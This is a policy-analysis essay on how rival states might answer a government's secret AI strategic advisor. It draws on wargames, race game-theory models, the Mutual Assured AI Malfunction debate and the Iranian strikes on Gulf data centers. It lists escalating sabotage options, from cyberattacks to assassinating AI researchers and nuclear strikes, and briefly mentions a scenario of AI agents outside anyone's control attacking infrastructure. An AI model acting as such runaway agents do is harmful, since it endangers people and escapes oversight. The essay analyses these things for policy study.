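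The remaining option is a crash program. Knowing that an advisor works removes the risk of spending a fortune on something impossible, as Hiroshima did for Stalin. But Stalin could send prisoners and soldiers to dig for uranium, and no government can get advanced chips that way. Electricity is easier to get. In 2024, "The Free World Must Prevail," an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned that China was still in the race, partly because it builds power plants quickly. Beijing's fastest option would be to take chips it already has from commercial companies and give them to one state project. That might take months, and it would hurt the companies whose researchers the project needed.

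### Making the advice less useful

Denying an AI advisor information requires no chips. New codes and a smaller circle of people with access to secrets would protect a government whether its losses came from an advisor, a spy or a code-breaker, so it could act without knowing the cause. Denial would also be easier for Beijing than for Washington, where Congress, the press and private companies publish much of the information an advisor could use.

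Unpredictable behavior helps in some situations. Suppose a rival can search only one of two ports for smuggled weapons. If its officials choose by habit, an advisor that has studied them might guess right nine times out of ten. If they toss a coin, no advisor can guess right more than half the time. They will then often search the less important port, though they can do so less often by weighting the coin. In a negotiation over tariffs, randomness is much less useful, because the holder mainly needs to know what the other side wants, and a country's trade figures and domestic politics reveal much of that.

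Feeding the advisor false data is riskier. The rival would have to know which sources the advisor relied on, and a system much better than human analysts might notice that the false reports did not fit the true ones. If the deception worked, the result could be even worse, because hiding forces or faking their movements might lead the advisor to warn, wrongly, that an attack was coming. In the 1980s, Moscow became more afraid after KGB officers sent it alarming reports that they did not believe themselves.

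The people around the advisor may be an easier target. Few would have access to it, perhaps a leader, some staff and the engineers who kept it running. A rival that recruited one of them could confirm that the advisor existed. Transcripts of its answers might be more valuable than the weights, because they would show what the leader was considering. A rival could also try to discredit the advisor by publicizing its mistakes. If this prompted leaders to have officials check every answer, the holder would lose some of its speed.

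### Asking for help or terms

States afraid of the holder could pool their chips and researchers, or share what their spies learned. But the holder could break up such a coalition by offering its members access. When the American government cut foreign nationals off from Mythos in June 2026, allies lost access too. A holder that treated its allies this way would give them a reason to look for alternatives.

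A rival might demand access to the advisor, but it would have difficulty knowing whether it was getting the same advice as the holder. It could send test questions with known answers, but the holder could supply a model that passed every test and was still slightly worse on the questions that mattered. Sharing would work best on problems where both sides could check the answer, such as a mathematical proof or a vaccine design, and worst when one side wanted advice about the other.

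Agreed limits on AI advisors would be hard to verify. Governments could agree to limit how many large data centers they build, since these can be counted, but they cannot see what a leader asks a machine. An inspector who could see the questions would also learn the leader's plans, which no government would accept. The Baruch Plan failed partly because inspection would have exposed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, and inspecting an advisor would be more intrusive than inspecting a uranium mine.

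### What officials and experts chose in exercises

Secret responses leave few records. Deterrence is also hard to study because, as Booth and Reddie (2026) describe in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, nothing happens when a threat works. Researchers use wargames partly to get around this lack of evidence.

RAND has run 52 sessions across nine scenarios about advanced AI, including Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, according to RAND researcher Rich Girven. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play members of the National Security Council 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they debate what to recommend to the president, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

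In the six runs of Two Moonshots, the exercise about a Chinese plan to build AGI within a year, Predd and colleagues found that players had to judge whether the technical claims they were given were true before they could decide much else. Players wanted the government to be able to quickly determine whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage or a brief one. Their responses also included the beginnings of a crash program. Many favored investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American companies, and they identified ways to give those companies sensitive or even classified data.

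The RAND exercise Robot Insurgency is about a different danger, but it shows what officials do when they cannot tell who is behind an event. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND ran the exercise four times that year with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. Players wanted to mobilize against China around Taiwan if it was responsible, but to work with it quickly if the cause was a runaway AI. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centers. A government that suspected an AI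 advisor but had no proof would be in much the same position, and new codes would make sense whether or not its suspicion was correct.

These exercises are reasonable evidence of how Washington would respond if it were the rival, but the players had only two hours, had no careers at stake and usually had some prior interest in AI. RAND's notetakers recorded the discussion but did not poll the players, so the results cannot be given as percentages.

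Exercises with American players can show much less about Beijing or Moscow. Any government would have to find out whether a reported breakthrough was real, so that part of the results probably applies everywhere. But American players can only guess how much risk Chinese leaders would accept, whether their officials would dare to bring them bad news, and how they would read American intentions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises played by senior German, Dutch and French officials. That widens the range of views, but all three countries are American allies.

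*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, describes an exercise held on July 21, 2026, in which members of Congress played the U.S. government and an AI agent played the Chinese government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and a lead of three tokens won a target. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. By its third move, it was attacking the data and software that Americans used to schedule cargo, to lead them into bad decisions.

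This is the closest any of the exercises came to denial by false data. CSIS concluded that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but nobody compared its moves with what Chinese officials would have done. The rules also favored an attacker that concentrated on whatever the Americans had left exposed, which by the third move was the logistics software. An agent trained on past operations may also be bad at predicting how a rival would respond to something as new as an AI advisor.

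### How long earlier leads lasted

The value of these responses depends on how long the lead would last without them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared races for several technologies. The dates below are for the first successful test or flight, except in the last row, which gives the year of deployment.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
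| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear device | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| ICBM | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
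| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Several of these gaps depend on what counts as success. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the American one. The first American in space did not reach orbit, and the first American orbit came ten months after Yuri Gagarin's. For ICBMs, the definition determines which country came first. Bostrom gives 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, which roughly fits when the missiles were ready for use, but the Soviet missile flew first. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on races that rested on mistaken beliefs, dates that flight to August 26, 1957, which was the day Moscow announced it, five days after the test.

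The gaps in the table run from weeks to about five years, but they probably understate how long a lead over most countries would last, because both superpowers were already working on nearly everything listed. China, which started later and with fewer resources, tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States. In AI, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, but OpenAI was selling o1, and a secret model would give followers less to learn from.

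Bostrom was interested in how a lead compares with the speed of progress. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would complete the transition before the next one began it. If the transition took years, several projects would go through it together. For an advisor that was merely excellent, a lead of four months might last through a single crisis, while a lead of five years could cover most of a rival's important negotiations.

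### When racing is the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when a country gains by racing. Two countries each choose between careful development and racing, which means going faster and spending less on reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either races, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

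Against a careful opponent, racing is the better choice when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by improving its chance of coming first. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the left side is 2.4. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| Its choice | Opponent is careful | Opponent races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, c = 1 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Race, c = 1 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Careful, c = 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
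| Race, c = 3 | 5.4 | 3 |

With c = 1, racing is better whatever the opponent does, so both countries race and get 5 each when they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, a country does best by copying its opponent, and both would be content to stay careful if each trusted the other.

The right-hand column matters most for a rival that has just learned of an AI advisor, because the holder has probably been racing already. Racing beats caution by 2.4 in that column at either value of c. The rival bears c whether or not it races, so even a very large danger gives it no reason to hold back. This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer lowered the rival's payoff by more than 2.4, caution would become the better reply, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would alter the game. The model also ends when one country gets AGI,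 so it fits a race for the next, better advisor more closely than an attempt to catch up with the first.

Sharing access would affect the race by raising B. If the holder let its rival use the advisor and B rose from 2 to 7, the gain from racing would fall from 2.4 to 0.9. Because that is below 1, neither country would want to race against a careful one, even with c = 1. An offer of access might therefore slow a race even if the rival suspected that its version was somewhat worse.

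Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue over many rounds, with a probability p in each that nobody reaches AGI. Meanwhile, a country earns C per round if both are careful and F if it races alone. If both must stick to one policy until AGI arrives, joint caution holds when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With c = 1 and the other numbers as before, the careful country has to earn at least 0.16 more per round than a lone racer when p is 0.9, and at least 1.4 more when p is 0.5. So caution is harder to sustain when leaders think AGI is close. Caution probably wouldn't earn more at all, since a country that develops AI faster should usually have better products to sell. Joint caution is easier to sustain if each country threatens to race forever once the other does, but the threat works only if each can tell when the other has started, and that could take years with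 an AI advisor.

Others are more hopeful. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive should also expect a race to bring war or loss of control. They see the two countries as facing a problem of trust, as in the example with c = 3. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. They may all be right about superintelligence. But the model depends on the danger leaders perceive, and leaders might well see less danger in a system that only answers questions. They would then behave as in the example with c = 1.

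### A ranking of the likely responses

The ranking below runs from most to least likely and is an inference from the historical cases, the exercises and the model. It assumes a rival like China, with good AI companies and intelligence services, whose leaders are convinced that another state has an AI advisor. The times are rough guesses.

| Response | Likelihood | Time until it helps |
|---|---|---|
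| New codes, closed channels, fewer people with access to secrets | Almost certain | Days to months |
| Spying on the people who use or run the advisor | Almost certain | Weeks with agents in place, otherwise a year or more |
| Attempts to steal the weights | Very likely | Months to years, then almost at once |
| Larger and more centralized AI program | Very likely | Months to move existing chips, years for new factories |
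| Distilling a related public model | Very likely if one exists | Weeks to months |
| False data and deliberate unpredictability | Likely, on a small scale | Months |
| Seeking allies or demanding shared access | Likely to try, unlikely to get full access | Months to years |
| Agreed limits on using advisors | Unlikely | Years |

Changing codes ranks first, and that placement is the most certain. It takes few resources, helps against several threats at once and needs nobody's consent, and governments that learned their codes were broken repeatedly did it. The crash program's position is less certain. China did not start one after Mythos, but it already had a large effort under way, and proof that another government was using an advisor against it would alarm China more than a model it could read about in the press.

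The order would be different for a country without advanced AI companies. It could still change its codes, but a crash program would probably take too long to be worth starting, and its data centers might not be able to run a stolen model. Its best chance of getting an advisor would be to ask a stronger state for access, though that state might see every question the country asked.

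## Whether rivals would attack to stop an AI advisor

To switch the advisor off, a rival would have to go beyond those responses and damage the computers that run it, cut their power or target the people who maintain them. The best-known argument that governments would go this far is about superintelligence. An advisor is a smaller threat because it takes no action itself, but much of the argument still applies.

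### Why states might sabotage each other's AI

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let another build superintelligence alone. The builder could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat would discourage anyone from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

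In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the main trigger for the sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country only months ahead might then pull far ahead of everyone else. They write that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem.

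They also think sabotage would work. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage could start small. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what China might do to stop an American project, from the mildest step to the most extreme. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

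1. Cyberattacks on data centers and on the training of models.
2. Covert damage, such as paying American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or grid connections.
3. A campaign of assassinations against leading AI researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centers and the power grid with conventional warheads.
5. Strikes on the same targets with small nuclear weapons.
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across the country.

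Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply from the first step to the last. The fourth step is more dangerous than it looks, because China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear in flight. American officers would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption, though it would really be preventive.

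### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

To deter someone, a state normally has to make clear what it will punish. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal does not meet this condition. Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence by adding a little computing power at a time, and no single addition would seem worth a war.

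Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, because rivals may not have wanted to take down the American power grid anyway. The reply also does little for the case of an advisor, because a leader who asks a machine for advice has not started a recursion. A rival could announce that it would treat the use of an advisor as a cause for attack, but it could not see when the holder had started using one.

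Some critics doubt that rivals could follow each other's progress at all. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The uncertainty would indeed exist anyway, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes mistakes more dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects both sides to watch each other with near-paranoia and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

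Fear of escalation might also deter rivals from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states begin with mild sabotage and increase it gradually, so that each side learns how worried the other is while there is still time to negotiate. This could work with cyberattacks, which governments already tolerate to some extent, but it is less plausible once attackers start cutting power lines. Delaney notes that AI facilities are so closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces that an attack on them may look worse than the attacker intended.

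A rival that expects to catch up has little reason to risk an attack. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025 and thought it could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI doing its own research could turn a six-month lead into an overwhelming one. So they disagree mostly about how fast AI would improve at that point. If an AI advisor did not speed up AI research, a rival could still hope to catch up.

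The attacker must also be able to hit the important targets. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centers, spread its training over several places or move underground. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these measures would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind. They have a good point about training, which for now needs enormous sites, but running a finished model needs much less.

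The hardest objection to answer comes from three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that gives up its program under threat loses about as much as it would by being attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful, because they would force the state to spend money on protection and steer it toward less alarming methods. This is a more modest claim than their original one, since it accepts that a determined state would keep going.

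Mathematical models don't settle whether rivals would attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes the American-Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by sabotaging the other, though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first to the model made the rivalry worse. Shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create room for cooperation. These results support Hendrycks and his colleagues on the temptation to sabotage, but give little support to their hope that it would produce stability.

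### The conditions for a preventive attack

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low by asking what would have to be true for an attack to make sense. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. The last column below applies each variable to an AI advisor.

| Variable | An attack is more likely if | With an AI advisor |
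|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It is large, fast and lasting | Uncertain, and probably gradual |
| How well an attack would work | There are few targets, all vulnerable | Poorly, if the holder has copied the model |
| What an attack would cost | The target cannot hit back hard | Far too much, if the holder has nuclear weapons |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect war or intolerable demands | A long run of lost negotiations might convince them |

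An attack becomes a serious possibility only if leaders believe nearly all of the following: that AI is about to put them at the mercy of their enemies, that this would be permanent, that those enemies are bent on destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that using force wouldn't start a general war that might destroy them anyway. Few governments have believed all of this about a rival's new technology. Kennedy's officials feared a Chinese bomb in 1963, but they were never confident that an attack would work or stay limited.

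Burdette and Demelash expect less pressure to attack if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because lagging states would have time to catch up. Unlike most uses of AI, an advisor needs no new factories or military training, so a leader could benefit from it on the first day. But it improves only the decisions the leader makes with its help, and big decisions come one at a time. Mazarr goes further and lists strategic decision-making among the fields too complex and unpredictable for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If he is right, even a superb advisor would shift power less than either its owner or its rivals expected.

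Uncertainty about what AGI will bring could make the pressure to act especially strong, or it could make leaders reluctant to gamble on a danger they cannot measure, according to the abstract of another RAND paper, reprinted on an Argentine site as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The American debate over China's bomb fits the second possibility better.

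If states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, as Burdette and Demelash found, a government with an AI advisor might be a greater danger to its rivals than they are to it. The government could ask the advisor how to stop rivals from building their own, and the advice might be very good.

Some American analysts already want their government to study attacks of this kind. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes on competition with China. It recommends that officials hold an exercise to rehearse when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI program, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The options Stokes wants officials to consider include strikes on Chinese data centers. An AI-generated entry in an incident database,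 OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), overstates this in its headline, since the report proposes only that officials study such strikes. The Joint Chiefs had a plan in December 1963 for bombing China's nuclear plants, but the United States never carried it out.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

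| Premise | Probability | What it rests on | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | AI research by AI could turn a small lead into dominance, slowly enough for Chinese intelligence to notice | Nuclear forces would be hard to disable; many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence |
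| China then acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Beijing could not trust American promises once the United States was dominant | Fear of retaliation; no clear red line; hope of catching up |
| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might agree to slow down too | Hawks might prevail; Washington might think China was bluffing, or keep going at protected sites |

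Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, or about 25 percent.

This is the probability that sabotage or the threat of it holds American AI back and the United States accepts the result, not the probability of war. On Delaney's numbers, China acts in 42 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.6), and the United States refuses to back down in 40 percent of those. The outcome most likely to end in war therefore has a probability of about 17 percent. But the 42 percent includes cyberattacks, which are the most likely form of sabotage and the least likely to start a war.

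The estimates are judgments, and small changes to each have a large combined effect. Lowering every estimate by ten points would make the result 15 percent, and raising every estimate by ten points would make it 39 percent. The premises also affect one another in ways that the multiplication hides. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate, and an American government that expected to be attacked and then to give way might never race openly.

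For an AI advisor, the first premise is the weakest. Losing arguments to a better-advised government would be bad for China, but its leaders seem unlikely to conclude that this would end their rule or their country's status as a great power. If the first probability were 30 percent instead of 70, the final figure would fall to about 11 percent. It would rise again if Beijing thought the advisor was helping American scientists build its successor.

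### Would the attack work?

The bargaining model assumed that a war settles matters for good. An attack on an AI advisor might well fail to do so. Let q be the probability that the attack stops the shift in power. If it does, the rival keeps its present chance of winning, p1, in the future. If it doesn't, the chance drops to p2 as before. Attacking is then worth

p1 + W[q × p1 + (1 − q) × p2] − C_D,

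while the best peace offer is still worth 1 + p2W + C_R. Attacking is better when

qW(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + C_D + C_R.

With the original numbers (p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2, W = 9 and both costs 0.5), the left side is 3.6q and the right side is 1.4, so the rival attacks only if q is above about 0.39. The table shows how that threshold changes with the size of the power shift and the cost of war to the rival.

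| Rival's later chance of winning (p2) | q needed if C_D = 0.5 | q needed if C_D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | Attack never pays |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | Attack never pays |
| 0.5 | Attack never pays | Attack never pays |

These thresholds are probably too low, because they assume that a failed attack leaves the rival no worse off than if it had waited. A holder angered by the attack might take everything. In that case, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.39 to 0.59.

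They also assume that the holder makes the most generous offer it can credibly make. If it bargains as hard as the rising state in Fearon's model, peace is worth less to the rival and attacking becomes more attractive. With C_D at 4, for example, the rival never gains by attacking a generous holder, but it does gain once q passes about 0.81 if the holder bargains hard and would also take everything after a failed attack.

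The value of q depends largely on how many copies of the advisor exist and what it takes to run one. A model with two trillion weights of one byte each takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in two servers, have enough memory to hold it. A government could keep such an advisor in the basement of an embassy and would still have it if a rival destroyed the data center that trained it.

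Suppose the holder keeps working copies at several sites, and the rival has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The rival must destroy them all, so q, its chance of success, is 0.9 with one site, about 0.59 (0.9⁵) with five, and just below 0.39 with nine. This assumes that the rival knows where every site is. If there were a 50 percent chance of one more copy at a site unknown to the rival, q would be below 0.5 even with a single known site.

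Rivals have far more reason to attack an advisor that depends on a single large site. The best advisor might need tens of thousands of chips working for hours on each hard question, and the holder might have only one place with enough of them. Copies of the weights would survive an attack, but for a while nobody could use them fully. Extreme secrecy can also make an attack more attractive, because a leader who fears theft by spies may allow only one copy, in one guarded building, where bombs could destroy it.

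Even a successful attack may only delay the advisor. If the holder could restore it after a few years, and those years made up a third of the value the rival placed on the future, then a strike with a 90 percent chance of success would count as only 0.3 in the inequality, below the threshold of 0.39. An attack on training sites might cause a longer delay, because it would also hold up the next advisor, and chips and power connections take years to replace.

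The rival must also be right that the advisor exists. In the example of ten disputes, a rival that watched the holder win eight ended up about 25 percent sure that it did. Multiplying the expected gain from attacking by that probability reduces the left side of the inequality to at most 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9. This is below 1.4, so the rival should not attack on this evidence, even if the strike were certain to work.

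### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Until 2026 no state was known to have attacked a big commercial data center. On March 1 of that year, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS. Two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck", according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026), and one in Bahrain was damaged when a drone landed nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had aimed at Amazon. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported that banking and payment services failed as a result.

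Attacks apparently continued after the initial deal to end the war. In July, a month after the deal, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). They may have exaggerated, as armed forces often do about their own strikes. By September, damage from the war had permanently destroyed some customers' data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

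The strikes show that data centers are easy to damage. Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running, but Iran disabled two zones at once with drones. A holder that relied on a few ordinary commercial buildings would be taking a serious risk.

Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI system. Iran was already at war and under heavy bombardment. CNN's account, in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes the data centers as targets, along with refineries, oil exports and tourist sites, in a strategy of answering military force with economic pain. The American military used Amazon's cloud for AI, including an unclassified version of Claude, so Iran may have had a second motive, but nobody has shown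 that the strikes interrupted any military use. The data centers were also in small Gulf states without nuclear weapons, so bombing them was far less dangerous than bombing one in Virginia would be.

Customers permanently lose data in a fire or a bombing if they have no copy elsewhere. A government would almost certainly keep a spare copy of its most valuable model, so an attack probably would not erase an AI advisor.

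### How likely an attack is

Suppose the United States has an AI advisor and Chinese leaders are convinced that it exists. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance they see it as a threat to China's survival as a great power, and use Delaney's 60 percent for the chance that they then do serious damage. The probability of serious sabotage of any kind would be 18 percent, most of it from cyberattacks. If one in ten such efforts went as far as bombs or missiles, the probability of a physical attack would be about 2 percent. The 30 percent and the one in ten are guesses, but doubling both raises the probability of a physical attack to only about 7 percent.

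The danger of attack would be much greater for a holder without nuclear weapons. A small country with an advisor at one known site and a hostile, much stronger neighbor would be in roughly the position of Iraq in 1981. The neighbor could attack without losing much and would have a good chance of succeeding. It would still have to believe that the advisor mattered enough to justify an attack, and it could often steal a copy instead.

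An attack would also be more likely during a war that began for another reason. Delaney notes that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI facilities would seem much less outlandish. Iran's attacks on Amazon and many past attacks on nuclear plants fit this pattern.

### Promising restraint

A holder could try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might credibly promise to avoid "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten another country's survival.

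The simplest way to reassure rivals is a public promise, since a government that breaks its word loses its reputation. But a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might not care much what they thought of it. Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. Both a peaceful and an aggressive government would want to avoid being attacked before their AI was ready, and the aggressive one has more to gain by waiting, so it would pay the same price and break its promise later.

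Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. In the bargaining model, if the holder would lose a deposit worth K by breaking its word, it can credibly offer K more, which adds K to the right side of the inequality. With the original numbers and q = 0.6, the left side is 2.16 and the right side is 1.4, so a deposit worth 0.76 would be enough to prevent an attack. If the strike were certain to work, the deposit would have to be worth 2.2, more than twice everything the two sides are dividing today.

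The main weakness of restraint is that the deposit has to grow with the power AI brings. A sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that leaders change, so even a rival that trusts the current president cannot know who will be in office later or how overwhelming power would affect that person.

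The United States could also try to make itself unable to trample its rival, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also need proof that no other system existed in secret, which would be almost impossible to get if an AI advisor could fit in two servers.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure of the danger. It may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States will get that power first, or that Americans would abuse it. If the rival gave each of these three events an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, it would put the danger at one in eight. A few modest measures, such as a bigger role for Congress in decisions to use force, might be enough to keep it from attacking.

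With an advisor, though, the holder could keep a promise not to destroy its rival and still get the better of it in every negotiation. Fearon's declining state attacks because it fears a bad peace, and such a promise does not remove that fear. To help, restraint would have to cover ordinary bargaining, perhaps through shared access to the advisor or a limit on what the holder demands, but no government has much experience of promising to negotiate less well than it can.

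### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) assume that the United States may not be able to control how AGI arrives. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to get through the transition without a disaster, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

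In the model, this helps in two ways. If the holder spreads out and protects its data centers, q falls. If the rival makes its own forces and infrastructure harder to attack, p2 rises, because the rival will be less vulnerable later. Mazarr proposes something similar and adds a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI. He admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for the promise to work by itself.

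The main weakness of building bunkers to protect an advisor is that a rival may attack before they are finished. Suppose a rival thinks an attack has a 70 percent chance of success today but that new bunkers will reduce it to 30 percent in two years. If attacking is worthwhile only above a 39 percent chance of success, the rival has a reason to attack now that it won't have once the bunkers are built. Building them before anyone knows about the advisor would avoid this problem, but a rival that discovered the bunkers might guess what they were for.

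Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state that shields its AI project from sabotage will look as if it is trying to dominate everyone else, so they want these projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney argues that supporters of MAIM should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and computer security loose enough for rivals to see in, while those who would rather race should want protected sites and training spread over many of them.

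For an AI advisor, the case for protection is stronger than the case for staying vulnerable, because a holder can hide a copy so easily that no rival would believe the holder had left itself open to attack. But protection would not remove the advantage the advisor gives in negotiations. Even if a rival protected all its power stations, the other side could still know exactly how much it was willing to concede.
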